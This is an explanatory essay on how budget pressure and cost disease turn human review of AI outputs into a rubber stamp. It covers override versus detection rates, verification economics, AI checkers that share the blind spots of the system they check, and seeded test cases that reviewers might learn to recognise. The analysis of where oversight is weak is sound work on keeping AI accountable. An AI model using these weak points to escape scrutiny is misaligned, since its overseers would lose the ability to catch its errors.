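# Cost pressure in labour-intensive services and the erosion of human oversight

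## What counts as human oversight, and what is a rubber stamp?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an automated system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, schools, insurers and public agencies rely heavily on it. Their work takes many hours of skilled and increasingly expensive labour, which is part of why they buy AI, often with a promise that a person will check what the software proposes. This is usually called *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, an automated output before it takes effect. But checking also takes labour, which comes out of the same budget that the AI was supposed to relieve. Does budget pressure turn the check into a formality, and when does it not?

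*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which twelve people with marking experience checked exam answers that an OpenAI model had already scored. They had 20 minutes to find the model's mistakes in 82 answers across two exercises, which is under 15 seconds an answer. The researchers told them that university exam rules required a human check. Most started by regrading everything and soon found this unworkable. Afterwards they proposed skimming, or checking only a subset, such as answers with zero marks, answers with full marks, or those of students on the edge of failing. Some suggested choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

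The researchers ran the workshops to collect ideas for better software, and they chose the 20 minutes themselves, so the results shouldn't be taken as an error rate for real schools. But if a university had done this for real, its records would show 82 marks, each approved by a qualified human.

That record could come from a careful check or from a *rubber stamp*, a required human approval that would almost never change a wrong output.

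### Four places to put a person

At a 2025 seminar (proceedings published as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed forms of human involvement, four of which matter here. A person can approve each case before anything happens, or monitor a system that runs by itself, with the power to stop or overrule it. A person can also check a sample of finished cases for errors, or review a case only when someone affected by it appeals.

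Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate approval from monitoring by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, no decision comes out, so the person is a gate. Under monitoring, the decision goes through anyway, and the person is a switch. (They keep "human in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "human on the loop". Everyday usage covers both.)

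When staff run short at a gate, a queue builds up, which managers notice and which pushes the reviewer to click faster. A switch creates no queue, and the outputs keep flowing with fewer people watching them.

An organisation controls what it spends on sampling by choosing how many cases to review. The review usually comes too late to help the people in those cases, but it can expose a fault in the system before it affects many more people. Appeals cost even less, but they depend on the person harmed noticing the error and complaining. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A small number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are good.

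Baum and Laux argue against ranking case-by-case approval above the other forms. In their view, someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, oversees nothing, and a well-prepared monitor may protect people better. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), who quotes this finding in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs practical power to act within the time available.

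### What a reviewer needs

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for a reviewer who is present on paper but lacks the means to judge. The missing means they list can be grouped as time, information, skill, authority and motive. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the requirements differently, into causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They treat each condition as necessary, so a reviewer who meets all but one still does not provide effective oversight.

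Time is the easiest requirement to see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, requires that the window for a decision be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If marking an answer properly takes two minutes, 82 answers take two hours and 44 minutes. A marker with 20 minutes can check ten and has to guess at the other 72 or accept them unchecked.

People overseeing a system can lack the information they need even when they have plenty of time. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident in detail. The same problem arises in an office when a reviewer sees the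 software's recommendation but not the file behind it.

Lack of skill is harder to spot, because an unskilled reviewer may be working hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot.

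Human oversight can fail because the overseers lack authority. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. The briefing also describes a less severe and probably more common problem, in which reviewers may overrule the machine but fear having to explain their decision if the machine turns out to have been right.

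Oversight also depends on the reviewer's motives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Motives can also skew a check when there is no target. In the exam workshop, one marker looked for points that the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away from students, while another preferred to look for marks that were too harsh. Two such markers will catch different errors, even with equal time and skill.

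A reviewer who lacks any of these usually drifts towards approval rather than rejection. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, is part of the reason. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists.

### Why the override rate misleads

To show that their reviewers are attentive, organisations often cite the *override rate*, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes. The software records it automatically, but the rate doesn't show whether reviewers really checked the outputs.

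Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One reviewer corrects exactly those 10, while another changes 10 outputs at random. Because only 1% of the outputs are wrong, the random reviewer catches 0.1 errors per batch on average, and none in about nine batches out of ten.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
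| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs at the end | 0 | 19.8 | 10 |

Both reviewers override 1% of outputs, which matches the machine's error rate. They differ in their *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. The random reviewer has also nearly doubled the number of errors, assuming that changing a right output makes it wrong.

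The general relation is short. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection rate, and F the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. Then:

override rate = p × D + (1 − p) × F

When 1% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer's false-alarm rate has 99 times as much weight in the override rate as the detection rate does. An override rate of 1% is consistent with any detection rate from zero to 100%, depending on the false-alarm rate. The rarer the errors, the more the override rate measures how often the reviewer overrides correct decisions.

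The detection rate has to be read alongside F, because someone who rejects all 1,000 outputs also catches all 10 errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two using d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory that converts D and F to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. The random reviewer changes 1% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, so d′ is zero, which means the reviewer shows no ability to tell them apart. The careful reviewer scores about 5, after a small correction that keeps perfect rates from giving an infinite score.

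The override rate has one good use, which is to expose reviewers who approve everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This holds if there are enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a run of 1,000 contains no errors is about 1 in 23,000, so a reviewer who approved them all has almost certainly missed something. For a run of 50, the chance is about 60%, so approving them all is little evidence either way. If nobody has measured the machine's error rate, a long run of unchanged approvals may reflect a good model or a ceremonial review, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe.

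Measuring detection takes more effort because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. An organisation can pay a second expert to redo a sample, or it can insert *seeded test cases*, which contain a known error, and count how many the reviewer catches. Both methods cost money, which is one reason people quote the number that is free to collect.

### Who takes the blame

Even when a human check is only a formality, it makes a named person responsible for the decision. Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nominally in control of a complex automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it.

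Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, and a case that fit its argument followed two years later. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel whose job was to take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver glancing down. The local police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver's lapse was real, but the driver had already taken the blame before most people heard about the engineering decisions.

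The human operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its maker. Elish attributes this to the months of inquiry that came before the publicity and to the technicians having no way of knowing that anything was wrong. A claims doctor or an exam marker who signs off each case is in a worse position than those technicians, because the signature is a record that they had a chance to notice. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their coverage in the mostly American press, so it establishes the pattern but not how common it is in offices.

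The people in the crumple zone may see their responsibility differently. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. Knowledge and causal control are the usual tests for holding someone responsible, so by their own assessment these overseers met the tests poorly.

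A rubber stamp can therefore be worth paying for. It may satisfy a rule that requires a human decision, it reassures patients and parents, and it provides someone to hold responsible for mistakes. Sterz and colleagues report the criticism, made by the scholar Ben Green and others, that required oversight can serve mainly to legitimise imperfect systems. Oversight can become a rubber stamp without anyone planning it. Reviewers' hours appear in the budget every month, while much of the harm from a missed error falls on the student or patient, so a manager looking for savings will look first at those hours.

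### How a check disappears

An organisation can abolish a check openly by announcing that the software will now decide alone. Staff, unions, patients or a court can then object. Abolition may be the right decision if the check was catching little and the money would do more good elsewhere.

An organisation can also keep the check but cut the time for each case, without changing its rules. If the exam markers get 164 answers instead of 82 in the same 20 minutes, a human still approves every answer, and the override rate may stay the same. The change would show up only in review time and the detection rate, which few outsiders see.

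Or the reviewers lose the skill to check, because the machine now does the work on which they used to practise. Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how this can look. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The remedy for the stall that followed was to lower the nose, which every pilot learns. One of the two junior pilots pulled it up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, monitoring more than flying, and accident analysts have suggested that lost skill was a main cause. (Elish adds that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the loss of skill came bundled with a large gain.)

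Cuts to review time and losses of reviewer skill are both easy to miss, but lost skill is harder to reverse. A hospital that has cut its reviewers' time can restore it in the next budget, but this helps only if the reviewers can still do the work unaided. Otherwise, they will spend longer on each case and still miss errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing this directly by removing the machine at regular intervals and measuring how many seeded faults the reviewer catches alone.

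## Why do labour-intensive services get dearer, and what does that do to the cost of checking?

Reviewers' hours get more expensive almost every year, even when nobody gets better at reviewing. The cause is *cost disease*, or the Baumol effect, in which services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to other things because their wages must keep up with wages elsewhere. The economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s, liked to illustrate it with music. A half-hour piece for five horns takes two and a half hours of labour however advanced the economy is, but the players' pay has to rise with everyone else's or they will look for other work.

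### Baumol's two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divides the economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, machines and new methods steadily raise output per hour. In the other, which is made up of *stagnant activities*, output per hour hardly rises. The sectors differ in what the labour is for. People who buy an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can cut them. In teaching, the hours are much of what people pay for, and parents judge a school partly by its class sizes.

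Let L₁ and L₂ be the hours worked in the two sectors, a and b constants, and r the yearly growth of productivity in the progressive one. Output at time t is then:

stagnant: Y₁ = a L₁

progressive: Y₂ = b L₂ e^(rt)

Because workers can change jobs, Baumol assumes that both sectors pay the same wage, and that it grows in line with progressive productivity, as W e^(rt). He ignores all costs except labour. The cost of one unit is the wage bill divided by output:

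stagnant: W e^(rt) L₁ / (a L₁) = (W/a) e^(rt)

progressive: W e^(rt) L₂ / (b L₂ e^(rt)) = W/b

In the progressive sector, productivity rises as fast as wages, so the unit cost stays flat. In the stagnant sector, nothing offsets the rising wages, so the unit cost grows at rate r without limit. If r is 2%, the relative cost doubles in about 35 years (ln 2 divided by 0.02) and quadruples in about 70.

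The ratio of the two costs is (b/a) e^(rt), which does not depend on the wage, so freezing everyone's pay would not stop it from rising. Holding down pay in the stagnant sector alone would stop the rise, but only until the staff left.

If buyers keep dividing their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions, they get less and less of the stagnant sector's product relative to the other's, and it may become a luxury, as hand-worked furniture did. If society instead keeps the two outputs in proportion, workers have to move into the stagnant sector. Starting from an even split of workers, with productivity in the other sector growing 2% a year, two-thirds of the workforce would be in the stagnant sector after 35 years and four-fifths after 70. The economy's growth rate would fall from 1% to about 0.4% over those 70 years.

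Baumol's list of stagnant city services includes schools, hospitals, police, social services and "a variety of inspection services", so his argument covered checking other people's work from the start. But where a rule requires a human decision on every case, the number of approvals cannot fall as the output of hand-worked furniture did, so the pressure is to spend less time on each one.

### How well the evidence fits

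Prices fit Baumol's model well. William Nordhaus compared US industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). In industries where productivity grew one percentage point more slowly, prices rose about one point faster and real output grew about three-quarters of a point more slowly. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) also reports some evidence of Baumol's patterns, particularly in the prices of low-productivity sectors.

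Economists disagree more about how much of the growth in health spending cost disease explains. Jochen Hartwig (2008), in *What Drives Health Care Expenditure?*, used data from 19 rich countries to test whether spending rises when wages outrun productivity, and reported robust support. Atanda and Reed, in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reproduced his results but concluded that he had tested the wrong hypothesis. When they applied his procedures to the hypothesis they considered correct, they strongly rejected cost disease as the explanation. The same journal published *A Reply to Atanda and Reed* in 2020.

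*Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, by Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, points to a "sprawling literature" that applies Hartwig's strategy and finds a sizeable effect. But if Atanda and Reed are right about the flaw, many of those studies may share it. An earlier study by Reed, Atanda and Andrea Menclova, summarised in Atanda and Reed's erratum to Hartwig's paper, also found little evidence of cost disease in health across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

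Other studies report intermediate results. Pomp (2008), in *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, found that 1% growth in economy-wide labour productivity was associated with about 0.5% growth in real health spending. Lerch, Colombier and Brändle (2025), in *Determinants of Healthcare Expenditure*, attribute roughly half of the long-run increase in Swiss health spending between 1960 and 2022 to rising incomes, and find that ageing and cost disease also contributed.

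Rising incomes could also explain why services get dearer, and their effect is hard to separate from that of rising wages because productivity growth causes both. It pushes up nurses' wages, but it also makes people richer, so they want more care. In *Disease or Utopia?*, Xin Chen and a co-author (2014) separated the two explanations by counting teachers instead of money. If higher incomes were driving up school spending, Americans should have been paying for more teachers per pupil, but the paper found that higher manufacturing productivity went with fewer. This result is the most relevant to checking because it shows a fall in the amount of human attention each child got. However, it comes from one short paper about teaching, and nobody seems to have run the same test on reviewers.

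A second rival explanation is government subsidies and regulation. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2019) argue firmly for the Baumol effect instead. Spending on education doubled between 1980 and 2005 while maths scores stayed flat, and doctors' and nurses' pay has almost tripled since 1960. Helland and Tabarrok identify the rising cost of skilled labour as the common cause of higher prices in health and education. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepts that the effect exists but thinks they blame the government too little. According to a related Econlib post, the price of plastic surgery rose far less than medical costs overall, and less than consumer prices (32% against 47%). Plastic surgery takes a surgeon's time like any other surgery, so the gap with other medical costs suggests that subsidies and regulation explain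 part of what hospitals charge.

Employment has moved as Baumol's model implies. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times faster than overall payrolls in the US, the UK and Japan since the end of 2023. But it attributes this growth mainly to ageing populations and backlogs from long COVID, which would raise employment even without cost disease.

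I don't think this dispute matters much for checking. It is about whether cost disease accounts for most of the rise in national health budgets. The argument about checking depends only on a narrower claim, that an hour of skilled attention gets more expensive relative to things machines produce, and the price evidence for that is good.

### A rich country and a fixed budget

Baumol answered alarm about the cost disease by arguing that a growing economy can spend an ever larger share of its income on health and education and still consume more of everything else. Hartwig and Krämer summarise this argument in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality*.

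The arithmetic supports him. A country with an income of 100 might spend 20 on services. After 35 years of 2% annual growth, wages and income have doubled, so income is 200 and the same services cost 40. That leaves 160 for other things, up from 80. If the country now wants twice as many services, they cost 80, or 40% of its income, and it has 120 left for other things.

The extra income goes to the country as a whole, however, and reaches the hospital only if its funders raise its budget. If a hospital spends its entire budget on staff whose real wages rise 2% a year, and the budget only keeps pace with general prices, it can pay for 9% fewer hours after five years and 18% fewer after ten. If the budget grows by 1% a year in real terms, the hospital still loses about 9% of its hours over ten years, while the country becomes 22% richer.

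Baumol saw this problem in American cities. Reform mayors took office expecting to find the missing money in waste and corruption, and were baffled when they couldn't. Cities could not keep raising taxes either, because they competed with their neighbours for firms and for residents who could pay. Baumol thought cities could not solve the problem themselves, and he supported a proposal for federal money. He could therefore be optimistic about whole societies while being pessimistic about individual budgets. A school or hospital gets squeezed when its funder will not let spending on it rise as a share of national income.

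Hartwig and Krämer point out, however, that incomes have grown more unequal since the 1980s, so poorer households may be unable to pay for vital services that the average household can afford. Those households are also the least able to buy a second opinion or a private tutor, so they depend more on whatever checking is done by the institutions that serve them.

### When the slow part takes over the bill

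AI seems to solve the problem of rising costs in these services. If software can read scans, mark essays or draft decisions, productivity in this previously stagnant work starts to rise as fast as it does in computing.

*Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) introduced the idea of an *asymptotically stagnant* activity, which explains why the cure may be only partial. Such an activity combines a part whose cost keeps falling with a part that hardly improves. The total cost falls at first, but the slow part makes up more and more of it, until the whole activity behaves like a stagnant one.

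Baumol, in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, uses computing as an example, citing estimates that the "handicraft" part of computing budgets, chiefly writing software, rose from perhaps 20% to some 80% during the 1970s. Hardware had become so cheap that programmers accounted for most of the cost. If the handicraft cost of a given job had stayed constant, its hardware cost would have had to fall to a sixteenth of its earlier level to produce that shift.

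AI output with human review has the same structure. Suppose an insurer's software processes a case for $50, and a person then spends ten minutes reviewing it, at a cost of $10. The processing cost halves each year, while the review still takes ten minutes and costs $10.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | $50 | $25 | $12.50 | $6.25 |
| Ten-minute review | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
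| Total per case | $60 | $35 | $22.50 | $16.25 |
| Review as share of total | 17% | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| Saving from a two-minute review | 13% | 23% | 36% | 49% |

Review has gone from a sixth of the cost to well over half, even though the reviewer is no slower or better paid. Cutting review to two minutes would have saved 13% of the total cost at the start, but would save 49% by the third year.

If wages also grow 2% a year, the total falls for about seven years, to just under $12 a case, and then starts to rise. By then review is about 97% of the cost, so cheaper computing can barely reduce the total further.

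The two-minute review saves $8 a case in every column. One reason a manager would be more tempted by it in year three is that organisations tend to set savings targets as percentages. At the start, cutting the cost per case by 20% means saving $12, which a quarter off the processing bill would cover. In year three it means saving $3.25, which would take more than half of the processing bill or about three minutes of the review.

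The other reason is volume. At the start, $60,000 let the insurer handle 1,000 cases, which needed 167 hours of review. In year three the same money covers about 3,700 cases, but only if the insurer can find 615 hours of review. If it keeps review hours at 167, each case gets about two minutes and 40 seconds. The check then becomes weaker even though no one has decided to weaken it or cut the review budget.

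The numbers are made up, and the yearly halving is an assumption. Real processing costs also include licences, integration with old systems and staff to run them, which do not halve every year. The example also counts only the reviewer's time, not any extra pay needed to motivate careful work. But review's share of the total cost rises whenever processing gets cheaper faster than review does, whatever the exact rates.

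### The race between automating and verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it is:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

Here H measures how complex the task is, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is a firm's private data. As computing power and knowledge accumulate, c_A falls. The cost of verifying the result is:

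c_H = w(S) × t / S

In this formula, t is the time it takes to find out whether an output is good, S is the reviewer's experience, and w(S) is the wage for that level of experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, while it may take years to find out that an investment was bad. Experienced reviewers can anticipate the outcome without waiting for it, which lowers the cost, but they charge more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a novice and earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. The paper calls this possibility "verification cost disease".

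A firm automates a task when c_A is below the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when c_H is below B, the most it is willing to pay for verification. Some tasks are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify. The paper calls this the Runaway Risk Zone, and argues that it will grow and that firms will find it profitable to deploy AI there anyway.

In this model, tight budgets would lower B, the most a hospital will pay for a check. More of its tasks would then fall into the zone, even if the AI and the reviewers stayed the same.

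Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to erode, as AI takes over the junior tasks on which future reviewers would have practised. Each correction an expert makes also becomes training data for software that may replace the expert. They therefore regard today's human-in-the-loop arrangements as unstable, though not doomed. Better tools for inspecting what AI has done, simulated practice for trainees, and systems that become more cautious when oversight weakens could all stabilise these arrangements.

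The central result, a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check, is derived from the assumption that computing power and data grow quickly while human attention does not. The supporting evidence comes from other researchers' studies. One found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting it. Another found that trainee surgeons had to pick up essential skills informally once robots entered the operating room. These studies are relevant to the training of future reviewers, but they don't measure the cost of verifying an AI output or whether that cost is rising relative to the cost of producing one.

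I also have doubts about t. A wrong exam mark may not come to light for years, but a marker with the answer and the marking scheme can find it in a couple of minutes. Catalini and colleagues defend t as the period during which the reviewer remains liable for an undetected error. That liability is a real cost for a venture capitalist, but for a hospital clerk or a teaching assistant, t probably overstates the cost of a check by a lot. The formula fits best where reviewers can judge an output only by waiting for its results.

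### What could keep checking affordable

The savings from AI could pay for more checking. By year three of the example, the insurer spends $43.75 less on each case than it used to. It could quadruple the review time to 40 minutes and still spend $46.25 a case, well below the original $60. Careful review is easier to afford after automation, even though it takes up a larger share of the cost, but the extra minutes may not be worth buying. There are also competing uses for the savings. A hospital that bought the software to close a deficit has already committed them, and an insurer can pass them on as profit or lower premiums.

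Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic case for human involvement in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They argue that keeping people in the work is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run. Getting an AI system to good accuracy is fairly cheap, but getting it from there to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. At some point it is cheaper to stop improving the system and pay people to handle what it cannot. They calibrated their economic model to 420 tasks involving computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. At the level of single firms, it was worth automating work that accounted for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and most of the labour saved came from partial automation.

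This is good evidence against the idea that AI must replace everyone, but it applies poorly to checking. In the study's model, people do the part of the task that the AI leaves undone, so if an employer dismissed them, the work would visibly go unfinished. An AI output looks finished even when no one has reviewed it. Li and colleagues also find that when many firms share one AI service, which spreads the development cost, the best choice typically shifts to automating all but a small part of a task. Hospitals and schools that buy the same product from the same vendor are closer to that situation.

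Reviewers might become cheaper if AI took over enough other jobs, because cost disease depends on what workers can earn elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Automating the easy parts of a job leaves the expert parts, which raises pay and reduces the number of people who can do it. Automating the expert parts does the opposite. If software makes the diagnosis and a person only confirms it, the hospital may be able to hire that person for less, but that person may be less able to spot a wrong diagnosis. Baumol similarly feared that amateurs would replace professionals in activities that had become too expensive. Lower pay would not stop review's share of the cost from rising. Even if the reviewer's wage had halved by year three of the example, that share would have risen from 17% to 44%.

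The most promising remedy is software that makes checking faster. A tool might show the reviewer the passage in the patient's file that a recommendation rests on, or flag the few cases that need a close look. Review would then no longer be stagnant. Baumol's own example suggests this can happen. He counted writing software among the handicrafts, but Catalini and colleagues note that short pieces of code were among the first things people widely used AI to produce.

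However, the tools would have to improve very quickly to keep up. In the example, processing costs fall to an eighth of their starting level in three years. To hold review at 17% of the total, a ten-minute review would have to shrink to 75 seconds without the reviewer catching fewer errors. A reviewer with excellent tools might work that fast, but so could one who had started approving cases without checking them. Telling the two apart would require measuring the share of errors each one catches.

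The insurer could also have a second AI do the checking. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of this falls towards zero as computing gets cheaper, but a checker built like the system it checks tends to share its blind spots. They assume that the penalty for this is large but do not estimate it. If the second AI catches 90% of ordinary errors and none of those that come from a shared blind spot, and half of all errors are of the shared kind, it catches 45% overall. An insurer that tested it only on ordinary errors would believe the figure was 90%, and might dismiss its human reviewers as a result.

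## Why does careful checking cost more to secure as AI errors become rarer?

The insurer in the last example paid $10 for a ten-minute review, but it can't easily tell how much of that time the reviewer spends looking for errors. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal (here the insurer) pays an agent (the reviewer) for work it cannot fully observe. The reviewer's temptation to skimp is a case of *moral hazard*, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as a problem of actions that are costly to take and that others observe only imperfectly.

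AI makes a checker's effort harder to see. A marker who works alone and doesn't read the exam answers will produce visibly bad marks, but if software marks first, a marker who reads nothing hands in marks exactly as good as the software's. The better the software, the less an employer can learn from the results about the marker's effort.

### Paying for correct results

Suppose the employer pays R for each output that turns out to be correct. The AI is wrong with probability p. Checking a case costs the reviewer c in effort and catches a wrong output with probability q. An unchecked output is correct with probability 1 − p, and a checked one with probability 1 − p + pq. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × q, and a reviewer who cares only about money and effort will check only if:

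R × p × q ≥ c, which means R ≥ c / (p × q)

The table takes c as $1 and q as 0.8, and assumes that each wrong output does $2,000 of harm.

| AI error rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest R that secures checking | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| Expected pay per case | $12.25 | $124.75 | $1,249.75 |
| Reviewer's effort per case | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Harm prevented per case | $160 | $16 | $1.60 |

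Pay rises so steeply because the employer rewards every correct output, including the 99% or more that would have been correct anyway. At a 1% error rate, a dollar of effort prevents $16 of harm, so the check is clearly worth making, but an employer who pays by results would have to spend nearly $125 to get it.

Incentives don't explain all of this. At an error rate of 0.01%, the check prevents 16 cents of harm for a dollar of effort, so the employer should drop it even if the reviewer would check carefully without an incentive. With these numbers, when the error rate is between about 0.06% and 2.8%, the check prevents enough harm to justify the effort but not the pay needed to secure it.

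### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, named this the *human-AI contracting paradox* in a 2025 paper. Even when people and AI together would produce the best outcome, paying people enough to stay vigilant can make the arrangement unprofitable. According to Wharton's summary, a rational manager may then limit or delay the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

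Buying a less accurate AI would often be a mistake, even with a reviewer to check its work. An AI with a 10% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of outputs wrong. An AI with a 1% error rate and no reviewer leaves 1% wrong. At this detection rate, the reviewed AI leaves fewer errors only if its error rate is less than five times that of the unreviewed one, and the buyer must also pay the reviewer.

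Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already modelled a similar tension in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes their result that improving the AI can hurt a firm if people respond by trying less. A firm may even want to leave people in charge of decisions the AI would make better, because having authority gives them a reason to pay attention. An organisation can't rely on that motive if its reviewers have only nominal authority.

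A better solution is software whose mistakes are predictable. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, but every error falls in a tenth of the cases that the reviewer can recognise in advance. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so paying $12.50 for each correct output there is enough to secure careful checking. This costs about $1.23 a case across the whole workload, instead of nearly $125. Wharton's summary recommends this kind of specialisation, although the saving disappears if errors also occur in cases thought to be safe.

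### Does a cleverer pay scheme help?

Paying a flat amount per correct output is a crude scheme. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves two theorems about what other schemes can achieve, assuming pay is never negative.

One theorem applies when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs (a linear scheme) and reviewers care only about their average earnings. To keep effort above any given level, expected pay must be at least C/p, where the constant C depends on that level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. The theorem also holds for random spot checks, because an employer who verifies one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each verified one.

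The other theorem covers any scheme that depends on accuracy alone and never pays less when more outputs are correct, including bonuses for reaching a target and pay based on agreement with other reviewers. For a reviewer who cares only about average earnings, expected pay must still be at least C × log(1/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. This floor rises much more slowly than the one for linear schemes. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, but log(1/p) only triples.

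The proof of this more general theorem also makes the restrictive assumption that the same pay rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer gets a bonus only if a batch of 1,000 contains no errors after review. A reviewer who checks everything will earn the bonus about 82% of the time, and one who checks nothing about 37%. A bonus of about $2,220 is enough to make 1,000 checks worth the effort. The expected cost is about $1.82 a case, compared with nearly $1,250 when the employer pays for each correct output.

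So the impossibility is less absolute than it looks. But to know whether the reviewer has earned the batch bonus, the employer has to find out whether any of the 1,000 outputs is still wrong, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do. Yin and colleagues exclude this verification cost from their bounds and note that it would be additional.

### Paying for planted errors

The proposed remedy is to reward reviewers for catching errors in seeded test cases, where the employer already knows the right answers and can easily verify a catch. If 5% of cases are seeded, a check catches 80% of the seeded errors, and the bonus is $25 per catch, each check earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. That covers the reviewer's effort, and the employer's expected cost is also about $1 a case.

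The same $25 bonus works whether the AI is wrong in 10% of real cases or 0.1%, because the reviewer can't tell real cases from seeded ones. An employer who wants to plant fewer errors can raise the bonus. With 1% of cases seeded, it would have to be $125, and the expected cost would still be $1 a case. The employer also has to prepare the seeded cases, pay for reviewers' time on them, and withdraw any missed errors before they reach a patient or claimant.

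The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise the seeded cases. A reviewer who could would collect every bonus and approve everything else unread, and the employer would still record an excellent detection rate. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make the seeded cases convincing. Employers can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. They can also reuse genuine AI errors that people caught in the past, if enough are available.

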